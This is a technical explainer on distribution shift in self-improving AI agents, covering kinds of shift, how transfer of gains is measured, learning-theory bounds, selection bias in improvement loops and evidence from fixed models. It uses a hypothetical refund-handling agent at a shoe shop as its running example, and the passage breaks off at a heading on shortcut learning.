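# Distributional shift in deployed AI agents: when gains from self-improvement do not carry over to new inputs

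## What a self-improving agent changes, and what it means for its inputs to shift

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task, such as repairing a software fault or settling a customer's complaint, over several steps. At each step, it reads its surroundings, takes an action and uses the result to decide what to do next. Most agents today are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text and chooses the next action. This model is the agent's backbone. The code, prompts and tools around it, which control what the backbone sees and does, make up the harness. A self-improving agent is one whose own experience changes its later behaviour. Many papers call such agents "self-evolving".

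Distribution shift is an older idea from statistics and machine learning. Developers build a system on one set of inputs, people then use it on another, and good results during development do not reliably predict results in use. With a self-improving agent, there are two systems to consider, the agent before the improvement and the agent after it. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how well the improved agent does on new inputs and how much of that performance comes from the improvement.

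In this hypothetical example, an online shoe shop uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's refund policy, and issue or refuse refunds. For three months it handles only English messages and gets better at answering them. Then the shop opens to Spanish-speaking customers and sends their messages to the same agent. The English messages are the source distribution, the inputs on which the agent improved, and the Spanish messages are the target distribution, the inputs on which the shop now uses it.

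### One round of improvement

The loop begins when the agent attempts a task. Suppose a customer writes that the sole of her new boots has come off and asks for a refund. The agent refuses because she ordered them 34 days ago and the shop gives refunds only within 30 days. A supervisor then gives feedback by overturning the refusal, because the 30 days run from delivery and the boots arrived 27 days ago. The agent, or a separate model that inspects the record of its work, proposes a change, in this case a note to count the refund period from the delivery date. Before the note takes effect, the shop's software runs the agent with and without it on 200 earlier messages and accepts it only if the agent's results improve. If the note passes, the agent reads it whenever a new refund request comes in.

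Without that last step, reuse, the agent would not improve, and only one customer would get a better reply. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a revised answer as lasting improvement only if the revision also changes something that the agent will use again. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires that the change persist, and that it come from the agent's experience. It adds that the system must have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own, though it treats full autonomy as an aspiration and includes systems that fall short of it.

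The acceptance step determines which changes survive. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the loop for harnesses as diagnosis, proposal, validation and deployment. The loop looks for the harness with the highest expected success rate over tasks from a distribution D, subject to a limit on running cost and a gate that rejects any harness that does worse than the original on a set of validation tasks. If D and the validation tasks contain only English messages, a change that ruins the agent's Spanish can pass the gate with a high score.

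*Self-Harness* (2026) implements such a gate. A fixed language model proposes limited edits to its own harness based on its past runs, and the system keeps only the edits that meet an acceptance rule. The pass rate rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and performance held up on tasks outside the set that guided the edits. But the benchmarks stayed the same throughout, so the result is evidence of gains on further tasks of the same kind, not of gains under a shift. Validation tasks, on which the loop accepts or rejects changes, also differ from held-out tasks in the strict sense, which are used only for testing. A loop that judges fifty proposals on the same 200 messages may end up fitting those messages.

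Some self-improvement loops have almost no check on what the agent keeps. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two methods in which an agent keeps a memory bank of notes or workflows that it writes after each task and reads on later ones. Agent Workflow Memory summarises successful attempts into step-by-step workflows, checks new ones only for duplication, and shows the agent all of them on every later task. ReasoningBank also draws on failures and retrieves only the notes that seem most relevant. When Ye and colleagues read ReasoningBank's notes, they found repeated advice to use an API (a direct connection between programs), although the agent could act only through a web browser. The module that wrote the notes had no information about this restriction, so it produced plausible advice that the agent could not use, and that advice stayed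 in the memory bank.

### Text, code and weights

Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, distinguishes three layers at which an agent can learn: the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), the harness, and the context, meaning the instructions and skills that sit outside the harness and configure it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, instead divide an agent into two parts, the weights and a "scaffold" that includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. When asking whether gains transfer, it helps to separate text, code and weights, because a gain stored in each can be lost in a different way.

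The shop's written note about delivery dates is as true for customers who write in Spanish as for those who write in English, but the backbone can use it only if the agent retrieves it. If the agent finds notes by comparing their words with the customer's, it may not retrieve an English note for a Spanish message.

The loop might change the harness code after finding that the agent wastes effort on messages that need only a polite acknowledgement. It adds a rule that sends any message containing "refund" or "money back" to the policy check and gives every other message a short reply. The score rises on the English source messages but falls on the Spanish target messages, because a customer who asks for a *reembolso* now gets only a polite acknowledgement. The original agent would have read her message and dealt with it.

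Changes to the weights are harder to inspect. The shop might use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and reward the agent for each English message it settles correctly. This could strengthen the agent's habit of checking dates in any language, or its response to particular English phrasings, and nobody can tell which by reading the weights. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and scaffold updates as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context. Chase warns of catastrophic forgetting, where a model that trains on new material gets worse at things it could do before.

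*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study from Apple, gives reason to doubt that any one of these always carries over better than the others. The researchers had agents adapt both a memory and a small set of added weights in one environment, then tested them in others. Memory from each of three other environments raised success on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, but lowered it on AppWorld, a set of everyday errands in simulated phone and web applications. The added weights alone gave mixed results. The researchers could not determine which parts of the transferred behaviour were responsible.

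Carrying over an old gain and making new ones are separate abilities, and the improvement loop itself may stop working in a new setting. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that improvement loops whose design is fixed by humans depend on particular signals of correctness and may break down when tasks or domains change. They support this with an argument and some case studies, not a measurement. The shop's loop depends on a supervisor who corrects refusals. If no supervisor reads Spanish, the agent stops learning from its Spanish mistakes, even if its gain from English carries over.

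### Kinds of shift

Here, the input x is a customer's message together with any records the agent sees, and y is the correct response. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which response is correct for a given input. If both are the same on source and target, there is no shift.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, if a customer writes about broken boots in Spanish and the refund policy has not changed, the words are different but the right decision is the same. The shop knows this because it wrote the policy, and could not have learned it from three months of English messages. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts a move to another language as a severe covariate shift, under which a language model's performance can drop abruptly.

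*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in P(y), the frequency of the different correct responses, while the inputs that belong to each response look the same as before. Suppose a factory ships a faulty batch of soles, and the share of messages that deserve a refund rises from a fifth to a half, though messages of each type read as they did before. An agent that had raised its score mainly by refusing refunds more often would now score lower.

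Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives the example of the question "Which team does Messi play for?", to which a model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. In the shop, concept shift occurs when the refund law is different. The agent should refuse a request on day 40 where the limit is 30 days, but grant it where the law allows 60. With the Spanish message, the danger was that the agent would fail to apply a correct rule, but under a new refund law it can do harm by carrying its learned behaviour over perfectly, because the rule it learned is now wrong.

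Whether a shift counts as covariate shift depends on what the agent can see. If the order record shows the customer's country, the combination of message and country is a new input whose correct answer never changed, so this is strictly covariate shift. If the record leaves the country out, the same input now has a different correct answer. When the harness displays one more field, the agent may be able to solve a problem that no amount of skill would have solved without it.

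Finally, some inputs are of a kind that never occurred in the source. For example, a customer asks the shop to delete her personal data, but the agent has only handled refunds and deliveries. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is shown a fox. They call both this case and a changed P(y | x) "semantic shift", so terminology varies across the literature.

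Outside the laboratory, these shifts seldom happen one at a time, as Tamang and colleagues also stress. When the shop opens in Spain, the language changes, and probably also the law, the mix of complaints and some of the requests. If the agent's success rate fell, the drop alone would not show which change caused it. Experimenters therefore try to change only one thing. *IRTIQA* (Hashmat, Javed and colleagues, 2026) presents each test task in English, in Urdu translation and in a code-switched version, which mixes the two languages within a sentence as many bilingual speakers do. It keeps the correct answer aligned across the three versions and leaves program code and tool descriptions in their original form. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of transfer between tasks and languages, reports separate results for changing only the language, only the task, and both.

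### Four outcomes and two measures

Suppose that self-improvement has raised an agent's success rate on English messages from 60 to 75 percent, and that the improved agent scores 51 percent on Spanish messages. That 51 percent could have come about in four quite different ways, though people commonly describe such a result as a failure to transfer.

| What happened on Spanish messages | Spanish score before | Spanish score after | Gain in Spanish | Gain in English | Transfer ratio |
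|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score, equal gain | 36 | 51 | +15 | +15 | 1.0 |
| Smaller gain | 45 | 51 | +6 | +15 | 0.4 |
| No gain | 51 | 51 | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| Regression | 57 | 51 | −6 | +15 | −0.4 |

The gain is the agent's score after improvement minus its score before, on the same set of tasks. A negative gain is a regression. The transfer ratio is the gain on the target divided by the gain on the source. The low Spanish score could mean a smaller gain, no gain or a regression, depending on what the agent scored on those messages before improvement. Finding out which requires running the original agent on the Spanish messages too.

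All four patterns occur in the results of Hashmat and colleagues, who tested each agent and its unimproved backbone in every language version. One agent, AgentEvolver, generates its own practice tasks and trains the backbone's weights by reinforcement learning, entirely in English. With Qwen-2.5 7B as the backbone, its score on the DROP reading test rose by 0.100 in English and 0.106 in translated Urdu, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement carried over in full, but the final score was still lower in Urdu (0.340) than in English (0.534). On AppWorld, the same agent's task completion rate rose from 2.4 to 35.7 percent in English and from 0 to 20.2 percent in translated Urdu, a transfer ratio of about 0.6.

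Gains carried over less well with the stronger backbone, Gemma-4 31B. AgentEvolver gained 6 points on AppWorld in English but only 0.6 points, or one task out of 168, on code-switched input. Tool-R0, in which a task generator and a solver train against each other, gained 12.5 points in English and lost 5.9 on code-switched input. These Gemma figures come from one run per system.

An average gain can also hide a regression on some inputs. On SNIPS, a test of recognising what a user wants, Tool-R0 with a small Qwen backbone raised overall accuracy on requests translated into Urdu from 70.6 to 72.9 percent, but its score on requests about film screenings fell from 0.68 to 0.42. A shop that tracks only its overall success rate could miss such a loss.

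An agent can improve for both English and Spanish customers while the performance gap between the two languages widens. The gap changes by the English gain minus the Spanish gain, so it grows whenever the English gain is positive and the transfer ratio is below 1. Hashmat and colleagues observed this with Autogenesis, a system that rewrites prompts, tools and memory. On AppWorld, it gained 7.7 points in English and 6.0 in translated Urdu, and the gap grew from 14.3 to 16.1 points.

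The transfer ratio makes sense only when the agent improved on the source. It is undefined when the source gain is zero, unstable when that gain is small, and misleading when both gains are negative. For example, on Gemma, AgentEvolver's DROP score fell by 0.125 in English and 0.185 in translated Urdu, though a change in answer format may account for part of the fall. Dividing the Urdu loss by the English loss gives about 1.5, which looks like excellent transfer.

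The transfer ratio also depends on how the gain is measured. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained a model on English mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 74.8 to 79.2 percent in English and, on average, from 48.5 to 51.7 percent in ten other languages. The transfer ratio is 0.73 in percentage points. It is 1.16 relative to the starting scores, because the other languages started lower, and 0.40 relative to the room left below 100 percent, because they had far more room to improve. All three figures come from the same results, but a reader who saw only one could conclude that transfer was complete or that most of the gain was lost.

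*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as the part of a gain that persists on tasks the agent never encountered while improving, and calls the rest task fitting. It uses a measure of the last type, dividing each gain by the distance between the starting score and a reference score. This makes tests of unequal difficulty comparable, but it exaggerates changes when the starting score is close to the reference. For example, when one agent's score in a game fell from 0.903 to 0.728, the measure recorded a loss of 179 percent. Changes in percentage points, reported with the starting scores, are usually the easiest to interpret.

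The remaining difficulty is that results vary by chance between identical runs. Ye and colleagues ran an agent without any memory three times on the same 180 web tasks, and its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank added, the gap grew to 7.8 points. If the shop had run each version only once, the Spanish gain of 6 points in the table could be due to chance, since it is smaller than that gap. *Donors and Recipients* counts a loss as harm only if it is at least one percentage point, which excludes trivial changes but not noise of this size.

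A gain from self-improvement can be measured only by comparing an agent before and after it improves. Researchers can test whether the gain carries over to new inputs by improving an agent in one setting and testing both versions in another. Studies of what the agent learned can then explain why a gain doesn't carry over, and trials of remedies can show whether developers can make more of it do so. Learning theory can bound the error that a shift may add, and tests of fixed models and current agents can show how far scores fall on new inputs. Today's agents, for example, perform worse in some languages than in others.

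## What learning theory says about carrying a gain to new inputs

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose an update to the shop's agent raises its success rate on English messages from 70 to 80 percent and lowers it on Spanish messages from 60 to 55 percent. The shop looks only at the overall success rate, which weights each language by its share of the traffic. With 10 percent Spanish traffic, the overall rate rises from 69 to 77.5 percent. With 70 percent Spanish traffic, it falls from 63 to 62.5 percent, although the agent and the update are the same.

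If s is the share of messages in Spanish, the overall gain in percentage points is 10(1 − s) − 5s, or 10 − 15s. The update therefore raises the overall score if less than two thirds of the messages are in Spanish and lowers it if more are. In either case, the score on Spanish messages falls by 5 points.

A small average change in an agent's success rates can hide a large loss on a small group of tasks. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on such changes for agents that rewrite their own harness. Suppose an update changes the agent's success rates on the tasks it used to get right by δ on average, counting rises and falls alike. The success rate for a group that makes up a share w of those tasks can then change by at most δ/w. An average change of 2 points therefore allows a change of up to 20 points in a group with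 a tenth of the tasks. For a group with less than a fiftieth of them, the limit is above 100 points, so it doesn't exclude any possible change.

If the average gain is μ and the gains vary across tasks with standard deviation σ, any group that makes up at least a share w of the traffic gains at least μ − σ√((1 − w)/w) on average. In the shop with 10 percent Spanish traffic, μ is 8.5 points, and σ is 4.5 points if all messages in one language gain or lose the same amount. With w = 0.1, the formula gives −5 points, which equals the Spanish loss. The shop can use this formula without knowing which customers form the group, but it must estimate how much the true gain varies from message to message by running both versions of the agent several times on each message.

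### Reweighting the source

A shop that expects its traffic to change, and has some Spanish messages in its records, can correct the average in advance. The standard method is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira's work of 2000. It multiplies the result on each source input by the weight p_target(x)/p_source(x), the number of times more often that input occurs in the target than in the source. If g(x) is the gain on input x, then

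Σ p_target(x) g(x) = Σ p_source(x) × [p_target(x)/p_source(x)] × g(x).

The left side is the average gain on the target, and the right side is a weighted average over the source. When the Spanish share rises from 10 to 70 percent and the mix of messages within each language stays the same, every Spanish message gets a weight of 7 and every English message a weight of one third. The weighted gain is 0.9 × ⅓ × 10 − 0.1 × 7 × 5 = −0.5 points, so the shop finds the loss before the traffic changes.

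The shop can estimate the weights by comparing the messages alone. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) notes that this step doesn't require correct responses. But the method works only for covariate shift, not for a change in the refund law.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. If the shop has 200 messages on record, the 20 Spanish ones now carry 70 percent of the total weight. Effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 40, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 40 unweighted messages. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer raises the weights to a power. A smaller power pulls them towards 1, which makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift. The best power depends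 on things the developer doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is. In simulations reported in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an estimator trained on unweighted source data could beat the weighted ones even when the researchers supplied the true weights.

None of this helps a shop that has handled only English messages. For a Spanish message, p_source(x) is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the records contain no Spanish results to weight. The weighted average therefore leaves Spanish out. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) states that when source and target have nothing in common and no known link, the source generally provides no information about the target.

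English and Spanish refund requests both concern orders, dates and broken goods. If a developer described each message by these facts alone and ignored its language, the source would again cover the target. But the weighted average would be correct only if the agent's gain on a given complaint were the same in both languages, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

### A bound on the error after a shift

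Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error on the target without requiring that the source cover it, or that the correct answers stay the same. Their theorem is about yes-or-no decisions, so let the agent decide only whether to grant or refuse a refund. Let H be the set of decision rules that the agent could end up with. For every rule h in H,

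target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of English requests that the agent decides wrongly. It is the only term that falls when the agent improves on English messages.

The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two rules in H can change from one distribution to the other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of English requests and some fraction of Spanish requests, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of rules in H.

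The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H can reach. It is small if one rule works well for both languages. But suppose the refund limit is 30 days in the source and 60 in the target, and the agent cannot see the customer's country. If a fifth of the requests in each arrive between day 30 and day 60, any rule gets these requests wrong in either the source or the target, so λ is at least 0.2.

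To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½d. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. When a developer estimates d from samples of messages, the theorem adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

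For an agent built on a language model, the bound can easily be too loose to be useful. A language model can follow a rule that grants every refund, or one that grants every refund requested in English and refuses every refund requested in Spanish. These two rules agree on every English message and disagree on every Spanish one, so ½d is 1 and the bound on the error is above 100 percent. More generally, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily tell source inputs from target inputs in the representation that the model uses. A developer could restrict H to rules that ignore the language of a message, but would then have to show that the agent's rule is always one of these. λ is also hard to estimate. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), doing so usually requires at least some target inputs with known correct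 answers.

### From a bound on the error to a bound on the gain

Suppose, generously, that ½d + λ is only 0.30. The update cuts the agent's English error from 30 to 20 percent, which lowers the upper bound on its Spanish error from 60 to 50 percent. The actual Spanish error can still rise from 40 to 45 percent, as it did in the shop, because 40 is below the old bound and 45 is below the new one.

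Bounding the gain on the target also requires a lower bound on the original agent's error there, since that agent may have done better on the target than its source score suggested. The theorem also holds with source and target exchanged, so each agent's Spanish error is within 30 points of its English error. In the worst case, the original agent makes no errors in Spanish and the improved agent has an error rate of 50 percent. A 10-point gain in English therefore guarantees only that the Spanish error rate rises by no more than 50 points.

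Cai and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for self-improving agents. The gain in use is at least the gain in evaluation minus 2η, where η is the largest difference between any agent's expected scores in evaluation and in use. The factor is two because the original agent's score and the improved agent's score can each differ by up to η. They also show that η is at most the total variation distance between the task distributions in evaluation and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tasks.

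This bound is useful when the shift is small. If the Spanish share rises from 10 to 12 percent and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.02, and the bound guarantees 4.5 of the 8.5 points (the true gain would be 8.2). If the share rises to 70 percent, the distance is 0.6 and the bound is −111.5 points, which guarantees nothing. The scores actually fall by much less than that distance allows, 6 points for the original agent and 15 for the improved one. But a shop that knew these two numbers could subtract to find the gain and would not need a bound.

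Estimating the distance also takes a lot of data. Cai and colleagues propose sorting tasks into fixed categories and comparing how often each category occurs in evaluation and in use. With two categories and 1,000 messages from each distribution, their formula gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and the bound on the gain includes this margin twice. The method also assumes that an agent succeeds about equally often on all tasks within a category, which is unlikely to hold for a category as broad as "messages in Spanish".

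### Gains that are only luck

The discussion so far has used the true source gain, but a self-improvement loop has only an estimate of it and accepts an update because that estimate is high. Suppose a loop produces 20 candidate updates, none of which changes the agent's true success rate of 70 percent, and scores each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate will look about 8.6 points better than it is.

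The loop accepts this candidate and records a gain of 8.6 points, but the gain disappears on fresh English messages. If the shop skips that test and finds no gain on Spanish messages, it will probably blame the language, even though the candidate was no better on fresh English messages either.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) extends the calculation to candidates that differ in quality. If their true quality has variance s² and the noise specific to each candidate has variance e², only a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. With 20 candidates and both standard deviations at 4.6 points, the winner appears to be about 12 points ahead of the average but is really about 6 points ahead. If the average candidate is as good as the original agent and the 6-point gain carries over to Spanish in full, dividing it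 by the recorded 12-point gain gives a transfer ratio of 0.5, when the true ratio is 1.

In practice the candidates' errors are correlated, because a loop usually tests all of them on the same tasks and against the same current version. The shared error raises or lowers all their measured gains together, so it doesn't affect which candidate the loop picks. In Hu and Tang's runs, noise specific to a candidate made up 44 to 60 percent of the variance of its measured gain.

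In those runs, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three kinds of task: classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out tasks from the same benchmark. With 16 selection tasks, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

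The same problem appears in GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model analyze failures. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's question-classification score rose by 38.8 points on those tasks but by only 19.2 points on held-out tasks from the same distribution.

Testing the original and final versions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection removed the bias on average. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, and Hu and Tang calculate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. Any study of transfer needs this test on fresh source tasks as its baseline, because otherwise it counts apparent gains from lucky selection as losses from the shift. Stricter acceptance tests, such as the one in *PACE* (2026), limit the chance of accepting a false gain at each decision, but they also use only the tasks they are given.

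### Equal on the source, different on the target

A larger sample of English messages reduces selection noise but not underspecification, a problem that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought to wide attention. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the source but behave differently on the target.

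Suppose the shop's loop finds two updates. The keyword update is the rule from the earlier example, which checks the refund policy only for messages with certain English words. The order update checks it whenever a customer is unhappy with something she bought. Both bring the agent to 80 percent on English messages and would still score the same after a million more, but only the order update works in Spanish. The English scores can't distinguish the two, and the loop may well select the keyword update if it takes less compute to run. The selection could also depend on the sequence in which messages arrived. Measurements on trained models have found such differences on new inputs between models with equal source scores.

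Sometimes no update is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general argument, using two target problems that produce identical source data but need different answers on some target inputs. Suppose the shop has always worked under a 30-day limit and now opens in a country where the limit is either 30 or 60 days. Its records are the same in both cases, so the loop would produce the same agent. If 30 percent of the requests there arrive between day 30 and day 60, the agent's answer to each of those requests is wrong under one of the two laws. Its error rates under the two laws therefore add up to at least 30 percent, so it gets at least 15 percent of requests wrong under one of them. A better improvement method could not avoid this, because the source data don't show which limit applies in the new country.

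Letting the agent read Spanish messages without supplying the correct answers may not be enough for it to handle them well. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* explains, such a learner can have a target error of one half or more, no better than tossing a coin, even if each input keeps its correct answer and only one of two further conditions is guaranteed: the divergence d is small, or a single rule does well on both distributions.

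Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the difficulty persists even under very strong assumptions. Even if a small set of rules contains one that is perfect on the target, the number of examples the learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs. This helps the shop, which can collect Spanish messages far more cheaply than it can have someone work out the right response to each.

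*From Approximation to Emergence* describes testable learning with distribution shift, a recent line of work that relaxes the demand instead. The learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a predictor with low target error or reject the target sample. For the shop, rejection would mean passing the Spanish messages to a member of staff.

### Theory for agents that change themselves

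The results above assume a fixed set H, but a self-improving agent can enlarge H, for instance by adding tools, memory or new code. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such an agent can still learn reliably from finite data. They measure the complexity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. They prove that reliable learning can be guaranteed for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension of everything the agent could reach through its own edits stays below some finite limit.

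Their example is a learner that classifies inputs as yes or no with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. Without a cap on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any set of answers, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything. They propose two checks. An edited agent must beat the current one on validation data by a fixed margin beyond the estimation error, and it must belong to a set of limited complexity that the developer chose in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. If that amount is 2 percentage points, an agent that starts with an error of 30 percent can accept at most 15 edits.

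The theorem assumes that all data come independently from one fixed distribution, and "true error" means the error on that distribution. With enough validation data, an update that gains 10 points in English and loses 5 in Spanish would pass both checks in a shop with few Spanish-speaking customers. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) likewise proves that a model improves on its starting point once the benefit of the method exceeds the error from estimating with a finite sample. That guarantee also covers only an average over inputs, so it can hold even when the model gets worse on one group of them.

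*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) comes closer to what the shop needs. It gives an informal bound on how often an improvement causes a hidden regression, assuming that the effect of an improvement strategy varies smoothly with the context. If so, results on one kind of message would be informative about similar kinds. The researchers found that this assumption failed by a wide margin in their own training runs, and they conclude that the bound does not bind in practice.

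### The size of the shift

The shop would need to know how far Spanish messages are from English ones to use any of these theorems to make a forecast for Spanish messages, and theory does not supply that number. Almost every message is unique, so the shop cannot estimate a message's probability by counting how often it appears. Computing the divergence d requires searching all pairs of rules for the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two languages, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that such a quantity may be hard to estimate in practice. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) observes that most assumptions in this field cannot be tested in practice.

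Even a perfect measure of the distance between English and Spanish messages cannot predict which gain will carry over if it depends only on the messages. The keyword update and the order update are applied to the same Spanish messages, so the distance is the same for both, but only one of them works.

For agents, the distance between old and new inputs is not fixed. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) points out that one shift can lead to others as a tool-using agent interacts with its surroundings, whereas a classifier meets each change separately. An agent that misreads a Spanish request may look up the wrong order, and then has to deal with a combination of message and record that never occurred in English. An update that changes what the agent does at one step also changes what it sees at the next. Customers may also write differently once they notice how the agent responds.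 Cai and colleagues give a correction for this reaction, but to use it, a developer must set an upper limit on the size of the reaction before releasing the update.

The shop also can't safely reuse a transfer ratio measured for another language. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others. If the shop had measured a transfer ratio of 0.9 from English to French, it would still have to run both versions of its agent on Spanish messages.

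## Measurements on models trained once and then fixed

Most experiments on distribution shift use models, usually image classifiers, that researchers train once and then leave unchanged. These models are much simpler than an agent that answers customers, but researchers can train thousands of them and control what each one learns from. The versions of the shop's agent before and after an update are also fixed models, so this research can help predict whether the version that does better in English will also do better in Spanish.

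### New hospitals, regions and users

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in ordinary use. In one, a model classifies small patches of breast tissue by whether they contain a tumour. Its accuracy was 93.2 percent on new patches from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 70.3 percent on patches from a different hospital. Guessing would get about 50 percent right. Relative to that baseline, training gained 43 points at the familiar hospitals and 20 at the new one, a transfer ratio of about 0.47.

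Part of that gap could exist because the new hospital's patches are harder to judge. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which is harder to count in photographs of densely planted fields, whatever data the model was trained on. They therefore prefer to test two models on the same target data, where one model's training data also included some data of that kind. They did this for satellite images, in which the model has to recognise how people use the land. In the region where it did worst, a model trained on older images scored 32.3 percent on later ones, compared with 48.6 percent when the training data included some later images. The difference between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years, so testing each shift separately would have missed it.

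On a third dataset, a model predicted star ratings from the text of product reviews. Its average accuracy was 71.9 percent, but for a tenth of the reviewers it was 53.8 percent or less. Accuracy varied about as much among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, so the low scores don't come from the reviewers being new.

These drops are not typical of all shifts, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where scores fell and left out others where scores held up, such as product reviews from new categories and later years. But large drops still occur in recent work. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 69.9 percent under operating conditions missing from their training data. Models trained on those conditions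 reached 99.9 percent, so the task itself was not too hard.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that gains carry over, even where scores drop, comes from comparing many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained 99.5 percent of the variation in scores on a newer collection built in nearly the same way. For 162 models trained on the satellite images, it explained 98.4 percent.

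The models usually did worse on the target than on the source, but a model that was better on one was almost always better on the other. More training data or a different network size moved a model along the line relating source and target performance. Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every pass through the training data and found that they moved up the same line as they learned. This compares a single model before and after further training, and is the main reason to expect gains to transfer.

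The line is straightest on the probit scale, which stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent. Miller and colleagues derive it from a simple model of a shift between two classes of input:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the share of the useful signal that survives the shift, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model that improves from 50 to 60 percent on the source gains 7.0 points on the target, a transfer ratio of 0.7. One that improves from 80 to 90 percent gains 9.3 points, a ratio of 0.93, and one that improves from 98 to 99 percent gains 2.4 points, a ratio of 2.4. The ratios differ even though all three models are on the same line.

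The derivation assumes that the shift also moves the inputs in a random direction, unrelated to anything the model has learned. This assumption fails for a change from English to Spanish if the model has learned a rule that detects English words.

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. On the tissue patches, models with 95 percent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent at the new one, a case of the underspecification described earlier. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The line also fit poorly when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs that was independent from pixel to pixel, explaining only 44 percent of the variation. It explained 93 percent when the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs do.

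Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that the relationship can reverse in real data, with higher source accuracy going with lower target accuracy. In such cases, selecting models by source accuracy will miss the ones that do best on the target. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, traced one such reversal to noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that are irrelevant to the right answer. The shop would be at risk of this if its supervisor often made mistakes when correcting the agent.

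### Shortcut learning

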